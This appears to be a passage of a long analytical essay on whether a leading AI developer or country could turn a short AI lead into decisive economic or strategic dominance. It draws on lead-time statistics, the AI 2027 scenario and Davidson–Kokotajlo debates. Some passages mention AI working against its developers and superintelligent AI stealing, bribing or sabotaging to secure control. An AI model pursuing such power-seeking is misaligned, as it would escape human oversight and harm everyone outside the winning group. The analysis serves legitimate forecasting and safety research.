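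The other explanation is that speeding up tasks increases final output by much less, in the laboratories as well as outside them. When coding gets faster, a software company still has to decide what to build, test it, fix it and find people who want it. AI laboratories are similarly limited by the compute for experiments and the judgement of senior researchers. If the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported turned into research progress at the same rate as gains in coding turned into releases in the study by Demirer and colleagues, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast.

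Both explanations predict that laboratories will report high automation while the economy changes little, so figures for coding and adoption can't distinguish between them. The explanations differ on research progress inside the laboratories, which should already be much faster than before if the laboratories are ahead in a way that matters for a takeoff. Anthropic found no sustained doubling, and Epoch's index stayed near its earlier trend. For now this favours the second explanation, although both measurements could look the same shortly before a real acceleration, when people still do the slowest part of the work.

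These figures also do not show that one laboratory is clearly ahead of the others. OpenAI announced its research intern on 6 September 2026, and eleven days later Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research. The companies measured different things, but both had automated a good deal of their work at about the same time.

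## 2023 to 2026: how long leads in AI last, and how knowledge spreads

Tests that outsiders run on the models are a better guide to how far apart the developers are. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, had the longest lead on record. It topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models led the index, and Epoch AI found that the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The longest lead in that period was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1.

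Epoch counts the days between the release of a leading model and the release of the next one that scores higher. This measures how long each model leads, which can be shorter than its company's lead. When o1 took first place it replaced o1-mini, also from OpenAI, so the company stayed in first place for 194 days. The count also treats any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, had 161.0. The uncertainty range for each ran from about 158 to about 170, so the scores are too imprecise to establish which company was ahead, but neither was probably far ahead.

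The top-ranked AI model has kept changing. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

### How far behind the open models are

A wider group of developers behind the leaders publishes open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies now make most of the strongest ones. Closed models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude, are available only through services that their developers control. Epoch AI estimated that from 1 January to 28 May 2026 the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one.

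For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

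The average gap of 8 points also suggests the longer figure. Epoch AI put recent progress at about 15 points a year, so the leaders take more than six months to gain 8 points. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the best closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open models can.

Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Companies with closed models also keep some of their best systems unreleased, and the index leaves those out.

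The lag may also differ between skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, matches the best new open models with older closed ones that were about as good at hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind.

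The table adds Epoch AI's earlier estimate, its comparison of countries, and the newer results listed on its *Open-weight models*. The hacking figures for 2025 and July 2026 come from AISI.

| Followers and leaders | Tested on | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models | Many subjects | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models | Many subjects | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
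| Open and closed models | Hacking | 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Chinese and American models | Many subjects | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |

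The October figure for hacking comes from a different set of tests than July's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

### Looking backwards and forwards

All of these lags are backward-looking gaps, which measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. If the follower improves half as fast as the leader did, a backward-looking gap of four months corresponds to a forward-looking gap of eight months.

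An open model can therefore match a closed model only a few months older and still be far less able than the best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, was level with a version of GPT-5 only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. On hacking, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI warned that its own result didn't predict how long open models would take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In April, those two models had brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured.

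Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. In July Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 61 for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

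But a model can do well on general benchmarks and still be weak at hacking. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Its release therefore did not refute Amodei's claim. General benchmarks may also overstate Kimi K3's overall ability. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) noted that it might outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work.

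### Learning that something works

Followers catch up partly because the leader's products show them what is possible. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI kept most of its method private, but its competitors now knew that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights and a published account of its training. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho cites an estimate that R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, about a tenth of a speculative figure for o1.

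R1 narrowed the gap, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* points out that it still started 12 points behind on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview, but by then OpenAI had released a better model, o3.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that in each new period of AI, open models take half as long to catch up as in the one before. In the period of models that act as agents, which they date from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, open models took 4.8 months. The trend includes only three periods, and it depends on which model they take as the starting point. GPT-5.2 came out at about the same time as Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

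Even a small group can sometimes copy a breakthrough from limited information. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

### Training on a rival's answers

A follower can also train its model to imitate a stronger one, a method usually called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This transfers some of the stronger model's skill without revealing its weights or how its developer trained it.

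In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its output. Fast Company Middle East reported a complaint from Google that somebody had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it worked. Both accusers have a commercial interest in stopping cheaper competitors, but the method works. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, notes that about 4 billion tokens of text were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

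In DeepSeek's own experiments, a large distilled model came much closer to R1's performance than a small one. R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters (internal numbers) for each token, solved 79.8% of the problems on a hard mathematics contest. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do better on the skills their developers targeted than on general knowledge. Ho guesses that across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably less than tenfold. He adds that a model still has to practise by trial and error to reason well in many kinds of situation.

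The leader can make distillation harder. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes a filter that checks for queries related to distillation, among other subjects, and sends those it catches to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A rival whose queries trigger the filter therefore gets a weaker model's answers to train on.

### Staff, theft and suppliers

Anthropic is an example of staff carrying knowledge from one laboratory to another. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and about three years later its Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead. Researchers have also moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI. But staff move to the leading laboratories too, partly for higher pay. Ho puts the pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He doubts that staff moves help trailing laboratories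 much more than they help the leaders.

Knowledge can also spread through theft. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Finished models can leak too. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on a public forum. Stolen weights give a follower the leader's current model immediately, but not the ability to train the next one. If the model can do AI research, though, the thief can use it to work on a successor.

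Competitors also share suppliers. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on chips designed by Google, which sells the rival Gemini models. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would get access to up to a million of these chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Improvements to the chips help both companies. But a supplier that also competes could refuse to sell, and a follower without its own chips would then struggle to keep up.

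### Models that rivals can't use

Most of the cases above began with a product that competitors could examine, but developers have started to hold back some of their strongest models, mainly for safety reasons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes how, by November 2026, organisations had to apply through Anthropic's verification programmes to use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI also limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers.

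These limits slow the spread of dangerous skills more than they slow the spread of general ability. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is available to anyone with a paid Claude subscription. OpenAI withheld more in October 2026, when it published 722 mathematics manuscripts but not the model that wrote them, The Next Web reported. Rivals could read the proofs and even train on them, but they couldn't give the model their own problems.

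Companies also have their models for some time before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They estimate that Anthropic had Mythos for 114 days before it released Fable, if training ended in mid-February 2026. Lags measured between release dates leave this time out. If a leader waits 114 days and its follower releases immediately, a measured lag of four months means the follower is almost eight months behind.

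Such a wait doesn't always lengthen the lead, because followers have to test their models too. The wait matters more if the leader uses the unreleased model for its own research, because followers then can't learn from the model while it helps build its successor.

### Chips and money

Ho considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. A follower with a tenth of the compute can't run as many experiments, train models as large or serve as many customers.

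However, matching a leading model takes less compute than being first to reach its level. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, which scored 150 on Epoch's index in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 eight and a half months later, in April 2026, after about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh as many. To get ahead of the leaders, DeepSeek would have to find better methods than theirs or obtain many more chips.

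In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, according to *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues. China's average lag of seven months is based entirely on the years since, so the controls have not stopped its companies from following. Nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, argues that Chinese companies have stayed close despite the shortage of compute because they publish their models and build on one another's work.

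The controls may have more effect as American companies build larger data centres. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, though smuggled chips and rented foreign computers help Chinese developers, and China may eventually make enough chips of its own. He quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu AI as saying that the gap may be widening.

A leading company can also use its revenue to buy more compute. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annual revenue after it made its programming agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. A company with that much income can buy far more chips than a follower that sells its model cheaply or gives it away. But cheap open models take some of that income, because customers who need no more ability than those models offer have little reason to pay Anthropic. AISI calculated that a long hacking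 run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### A four-month lead in faster times

Leads in AI have been short at the pace of progress so far. If capability doubles every four months, a project with a four-month lead is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lead would make it about 1,000 times as capable, and a seven-week lead about 16 times. Short leads today are therefore evidence against a local takeoff only if the lag would shrink as progress sped up.

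The lag might shrink because a follower does the same kinds of work as a leader. Its researchers have to work out what the leader did, write the code, test several versions and train a model. If AI makes research ten times as fast, it could speed up all of these steps by as much. The follower's AI would be only as good as the leader's was four months earlier, but the follower would have the easier job, since it would know which results were possible. If its lag fell from four months to 12 days, the leader would again be ahead by a factor of two.

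The argument for the opposite view is that the leader has the better AI and can keep it for itself. Ho expects that leading companies will be able to run more of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the gap even if the difference in compute stays the same. Secrets might also be easier to keep if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would need to know the methods and, as Bostrom noted, competitors can't hire or bribe an AI.

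Training time limits how quickly a follower can catch up. Ho points out that even a company that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own. If training accounts for three months of a four-month lag, and AI can shorten only the remaining month, to 0.1 months, the lag falls to 3.1 months. With capability doubling every 12 days, the leader's capability would still be more than 200 times the follower's.

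But the leader has to train its models too. If each one takes three months, capability can double every 12 days only if each new model brings more than seven doublings, or if the company can improve a finished model without a full training run. The 200-fold lead therefore requires the leader to find a way around the training time and keep it secret, because a follower that learned the method would no longer need three months either.

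The evidence on leads comes almost entirely from years in which the leaders sold their best models within months. If a company stopped selling, rivals could no longer distill its models or examine its products, but staff could still leave, thieves could still take files and suppliers could still sell to others. The restricted hacking models are the closest test of this situation. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking and about four in general, as one would expect if restricted access slows followers down. But closed models led by about as much in understanding photos of furniture assembly as in hacking, and nobody restricts access to that ability for safety reasons, so other causes may explain the difference.

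A leader would also have more reason to worry about other leading companies than about open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all led within the past year and have enormous amounts of compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to automate their research. If one of the three stopped selling access to its models and kept every secret, another that was seven weeks behind could still make the same discoveries independently.

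## 2025 to 2026: whether a lead in AI could become a lead over the world economy

A company that stayed seven weeks ahead of its rivals would have the best AI, but others would still own nearly all the factories, power stations and mines. Starting in 2025, several writers tried to work out whether a leader in AI could also come to dominate production, and how long that would take.

### AI 2027

The most detailed account of automated research widening a lead is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows an American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to be good at AI research, and uses the best ones itself before it sells anything similar. *AI 2027* describes the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, which accounts for the time that experiments take. With a multiplier of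 10, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | What OpenBrain's AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Solves well-defined coding problems but fails at long tasks |
| January 2027 | 3 | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | 4 | Codes better than any person |
| June 2027 | 10 | Does most of the research, though the best people still add ideas |
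| August 2027 | 25 | Clearly dominates AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | A single copy is a better AI researcher than any person |

In the AI 2027 scenario, research speed rises much more slowly than the amount of labour. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its model, which together can do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the work become bottlenecks.

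OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. It steals the weights of OpenBrain's newest model in February 2027, and by August it is only two months behind. But it has half as much computing power as OpenBrain, and AI speeds up its research by a factor of 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. Although the American lead is shorter, it now represents more research. Six months at 1.5 times the pace of research without AI equals nine months of work at that pace, while two months at 10 to 25 times the pace equals 20 to 50 months.

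In one of AI 2027's two endings, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AI is working against it. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. In 2028 superintelligent AI manages special economic zones, where it converts existing factories to make robots and instructs human workers through their phones. By the end of the year they produce a million robots a month. Without any trade with the ordinary economy, the zones would double in size in about a year.

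China builds such zones too. If two robot economies start at the same size and double every year, but one starts three months earlier, the earlier one is only 19% larger. A lead worth many years of AI research can therefore mean only a small lead in production, at least until factories can multiply much faster.

The AI 2027 team has since moved its forecasts later. They added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for fully automated coding a year and a half later. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, puts it three to five years later than their earlier model did, in large part because they now expected smaller research speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Lifland said on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that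 they had tried to make the story as plausible as they could at that level of detail, though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true.

By autumn 2026, the evidence on research speed did not clearly contradict the scenario. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but in the scenario OpenBrain's pace doesn't double until around the end of that year. The scenario also has China about six months behind, close to the measured average of seven. The gap it shows between American companies looks too wide, since the top models of 2024 to 2026 typically led for about seven weeks.

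The later multipliers are harder to defend. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the scenario, reaches a multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* gives an example of what a 2,500-fold speed-up would take on a limited supply of chips. The AI might combine four improvements, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment.

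### How a fixed lead could become a growing one

Tom Davidson, by then at the research organisation Forethought, asked in 2025 whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. A country that did so might gain a decisive strategic advantage through ordinary economic growth.

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do people's mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more AI workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so a country that started out larger would also grow faster.

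He gives the example of two countries on the same growth path, one with an economy 50% larger than the other's. At 3% growth a year, the smaller one needs about 14 years to reach the larger one's present size. If it stays 14 years behind while growth accelerates until output doubles every two years, the leader will then be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will be 128 times as large, and it will have more than 99% of the two countries' combined output.

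The arithmetic is right, but the ratio reaches 128 only if the follower has to wait 14 years for the growth rates that the leader has now. An economy that is 14 years behind in size isn't necessarily 14 years behind in AI, and a country whose AI is seven months behind could presumably begin its own acceleration seven months later. If output doubles every two years, seven months of extra growth makes an economy only 22% larger. For a seven-month lead to produce a factor of 128, output would have to double every month.

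### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's own first worry was trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got the same AI at once and the United States stopped trading, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country that wants to outgrow the rest of the world on its own therefore needs more than half of world output before it stops trading.

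He thinks the leader in AI might reach that point. Between 1500 and 1900, Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8%. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, and America would produce 73% of the total. With the same relative growth, China would go from about a fifth of world output to two thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so they could in principle outgrow the rest as a bloc.

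The British example makes his argument look stronger than it is. Britain's share of world output started near zero and reached only a twelfth after four centuries, during which other countries copied its machines. An eightfold gain by a country that already produces a quarter of world output would be a far larger change.

A country that stopped trading would also lose access to goods it can't make. No country can produce advanced chips alone. America would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson supposes that a break in trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It would make up the loss in about 19 months if its output then doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. He therefore thinks a determined leading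 country might accept the loss, separate gradually to reduce it, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

The weak point is the assumption that everyone suffers equally. A leader whose advantage depends on chips might lose far more from a break with the Netherlands and Taiwan than a country that makes older goods for itself.

### Copying, which Davidson takes most seriously

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers can copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than America for long periods in the twentieth century by adopting methods that already existed. Once phones or robots are on sale, other countries can buy them and take them apart.

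Selling AI abroad could spread industrial growth as well as the AI's designs. Davidson imagines that America leads in AI and has an enormous supply of artificial engineers. To make physical goods, these engineers need factories, machines, materials and human labour, most of which are in other countries. An American company might therefore earn the most by selling its AI's services to a German manufacturer. The AI would tell German workers how to use German machines to build better robots, and those robots would help to build the next generation in Germany. Much of the new industrial economy would then grow outside America, where other governments could tax it.

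Who would keep the profits depends on how many companies sell the AI. A single American supplier could charge monopoly prices, but competing suppliers would have to charge less, and the German manufacturer might then keep most of the gain.

America could forbid such sales, but the ban would make it poorer in the short run. Each sale benefits the American seller and the foreign buyer, while no one in particular bears the loss to America's future share of world output. Companies would therefore keep selling unless the government stopped them. Davidson thinks a ban would take a large, coordinated effort, and that cutting off friendly democracies would offend many Americans. He considers a ban more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind.

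He is less worried about setting a precedent. Members of a winning group, like the conspirators in Bostrom's example, might fear that some of them would later do the same to the rest. But a country has a government that can stop its regions from breaking away, and a bloc united by a belief in democracy may not expect to split.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading, but he doesn't know whether it would try or succeed. He also describes how a leader could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system before technology reaches its limits, when growth will stop and the followers will catch up. Those resources would preserve the lead because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth.

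### One company with a trillion dollars

A company would have some advantages over a country. It can follow a single plan and refuse any sale that helps its rivals. But it would start with a much smaller share of the world's wealth. Davidson thinks it would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps gained by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have nearly all of the world's best mental labour but very little to use it on.

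He estimates that the world's physical capital, meaning its machines, buildings and other equipment, is worth about $400 trillion, or four times yearly output. No company could buy more than half of that, so to own more it would have to build machines that build more machines. Suppose a company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a rival has comparable AI. If its capital doubles every month, it has $512 trillion after nine months and has overtaken everyone else. Overtaking them would take almost nine years if its capital doubled once a year, which would give other companies time to build similar AI and factories.

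Davidson expected physical capital to double about once a year just after the arrival of AGI, so he bet against the company. He later decided that this was the wrong moment to consider. The contest over factories matters most after a software-driven intelligence explosion has run out, because the follower can then reach the same level of AI. By then the leader has AI far beyond human level and has had longer to experiment with robots, so monthly doubling is more plausible than when AI first matches people.

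A reader pointed out that the doubling time could start at 2.4 months instead of one if growth kept accelerating, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings of capital. The company would still complete nine doublings in about nine months.

In the discussion that followed, Davidson described the version he considered most plausible. The company has a lead of about six months and $250 billion of physical capital, which takes a month to double at first and less time after that. If the capital kept doubling monthly, it would reach only $16 trillion by the end of the six months, or 4% of the world's $400 trillion. To pass the world's total, it would need to double every 17 days on average. Davidson would still bet against the company doing this, though less confidently than before.

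The outcome also depends on whether the company's brilliant AI can make up for its lack of factories. People improve machines partly by making a lot of them and seeing what goes wrong. The rest of the world would start with far more factories, so it could make more machines and learn from them. Davidson suggested modelling the growth rate of physical technology as

g = (K^a · C^b)^λ · A^(−β)

K is the physical capital produced, C is mental labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b, which add up to 1, give the relative importance of capital and mental labour, while λ and β mean the same as in the core equation for AI research. Suppose the company has 100 times as much mental labour as everyone else but makes only a hundredth as many machines, and both start with the same level of technology. If a and b are both 0.5, the company's technology improves as fast as everyone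 else's. If a is 0.8, b is 0.2 and λ is 1, it improves only 6% as fast. Nobody has measured these exponents for AI much cleverer than people, and such AI might learn far more from each machine.

### How fast factories could make more factories

The company's chances and a country's both depend on how quickly an automated industry can reproduce itself. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates this without assuming any new science or self-improving AI. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables that list the buildings and machines each industry holds. He replaces the human workers with robots and chips, then calculates how fast the system could grow if all its output went into further growth.

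He estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots would be a small part of the cost. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

Davidson's totals, about $100 trillion of annual world output and $400 trillion of capital, offer a rough check. Even if nobody consumed anything and no machine wore out, capital would take about three years to double. Binder gets a shorter time because his automated economy would make mostly machinery, materials and energy, whereas much of today's capital is things like houses and shops, which do little to make more machines.

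The first doubling of total production would take longer because few robots exist yet and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder expects it to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. If people still had to do one task in every 20, output could grow 20-fold before a shortage of workers limited it. Moving away from fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years but would not stop growth.

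These calculations show what existing production methods would allow, but not what investors and governments would choose to do. Someone who shared an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar complaint. They agreed that his analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible, but thought it gave very little indication of how likely one is.

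Others expect factories eventually to multiply much faster. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss three stages, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build robots without them, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They also consider the case for an economy that doubles every week. *AI 2027* points out that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and that some insects and plants double their numbers in weeks. But cars can't build another car factory, and insects find their food ready-made. The comparisons suggest that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they don't show how soon engineers could achieve it.

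History doesn't rule out a world economy that doubles every year. Hanson estimates in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* (Overcoming Bias) that the move from farming to industry cut the economy's doubling time from a thousand years to fifteen, which is proportionally a larger change than going from fifteen years to one.

The table below applies several doubling times to a country with a seven-month lead and to Davidson's company. It assumes that the two countries start industrial growth at the same size and the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion while the company grows.

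| Time for output or capital to double | Leading country's size compared with a follower seven months behind | Time for the company to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.2 times | 17 years |
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 8.6 years |
| 3 months | 5 times | 2.2 years |
| 1 month | 128 times | 8.6 months |

If production doubles every year, the leader's head start matters less than the size of its industry. A follower that started seven months later, with twice as many factories as the leader had at its own start, would begin a third larger than the leader. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI but win the industrial one in this way. Binder's example of a dangerous head start is two years, which is long enough for the leader's production to quadruple.

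### Would copying speed up too?

Kokotajlo thought that Davidson overrated diffusion. He had argued in 2019 that even a short lead could be decisive if progress was fast enough, and he applied the same reasoning to factories. If the leader's economy were developing technology 100 times as fast as usual, foreign engineers would still have to buy its products, take them apart and work out how to make them. Kokotajlo expected this to take about as long as it does now, so the product would be obsolete by the time they finished.

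Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as it speeds up invention. The two then realised that Kokotajlo had been imagining followers with only human engineers, while Davidson had assumed they would have AI about six months behind the leader's, and perhaps access to the leader's AI too.

For example, a product might take people a year to copy. If the leader is moving at 100 times the old pace and copying still takes a year, the leader makes 100 years' worth of progress in the meantime. If the follower's AI makes copying ten times as fast, the leader still makes ten years' worth. The leader's gain is limited to one year's worth only if copying also becomes 100 times as fast, so that it takes about four days.

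Kokotajlo argued that AI six months behind would be closer to the slow case. In *AI 2027*, when the leader has a 100-fold speed-up, a project six months behind has not yet matched the best human researchers. Davidson accepted that six months could be an enormous gap during a software explosion, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers who think four times as fast and are much cleverer. He agreed that German companies with only Chinese AI might then be too slow to catch up.

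But the software explosion must end at some point, and the follower would soon afterwards have AI as good as the leader's. Davidson thought that if industrial growth still had years to run, the follower might recover much of the lost ground. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so the leader might already have more than half of the industry that mattered for future growth by the time the follower's AI caught up. Both thought it more than 5% likely that superintelligent AI could design and build microscopic self-copying machines in under three months, though Kokotajlo put the chance below 50%.

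Kokotajlo claimed that a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world from a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. At 100 times the normal pace, six months is 50 years of progress. But he admitted that America would probably catch up fast if Israel had 5% of the world's computing power and America had more than ten times as much. He kept the claim only for a case where America still needed six more months to reach superintelligence.

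### Companies that the leader can't replace

Davidson then raised another obstacle, which is that the leader would need the skills and machines of existing companies to expand its industry quickly, and those companies could ask for a large share of the profits. His best example is ASML, whose chip-printing machines nobody else can make. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, is in a similar though weaker position. If OpenBrain designed a better chip-printing machine with ASML's help, it isn't obvious which of them would get most of the profit. ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with OpenBrain's rival instead.

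Kokotajlo thought superintelligent AI would find a way round this. It might steal ASML's data, buy the company, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Davidson doubted theft would work, because such companies already keep their secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads. ASML had also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output. Even a much more efficient newcomer would need months to replace them, which could use up its whole lead.

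ASML's position depends on having another customer soon. If the leader could delay its rivals for years, for example by sabotage, ASML would gain nothing by waiting. Davidson called this Kokotajlo's strongest argument.

Neither man has shown how long it would take to replace ASML. The size of the lead probably matters more here than the quality of the AI. A company two years ahead can outlast a supplier that refuses to sell, but one seven weeks ahead would probably have to accept the supplier's terms, because equipment can't be built and tested that fast without an extraordinary advance in manufacturing.

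### The case that the economy would change first

Davidson and Kokotajlo imagine AI automating its own research and then moving into industry. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject that order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs first, and to earn far more there than in laboratories at every stage.

Their main evidence is that research accounts for little of economic growth. American output per hour worked has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. They attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to private and public research and development (R&D). About half came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge. America also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. A company that wants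 to earn money from AI would therefore do best to automate the jobs on which employers spend the most.

They also doubt that AI could do whole research jobs before it could do most other jobs. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's work need nothing but abstract reasoning. The others involve things such as handling samples, using laboratory instruments and planning long studies. An AI that could do all of this could already do many ordinary jobs.

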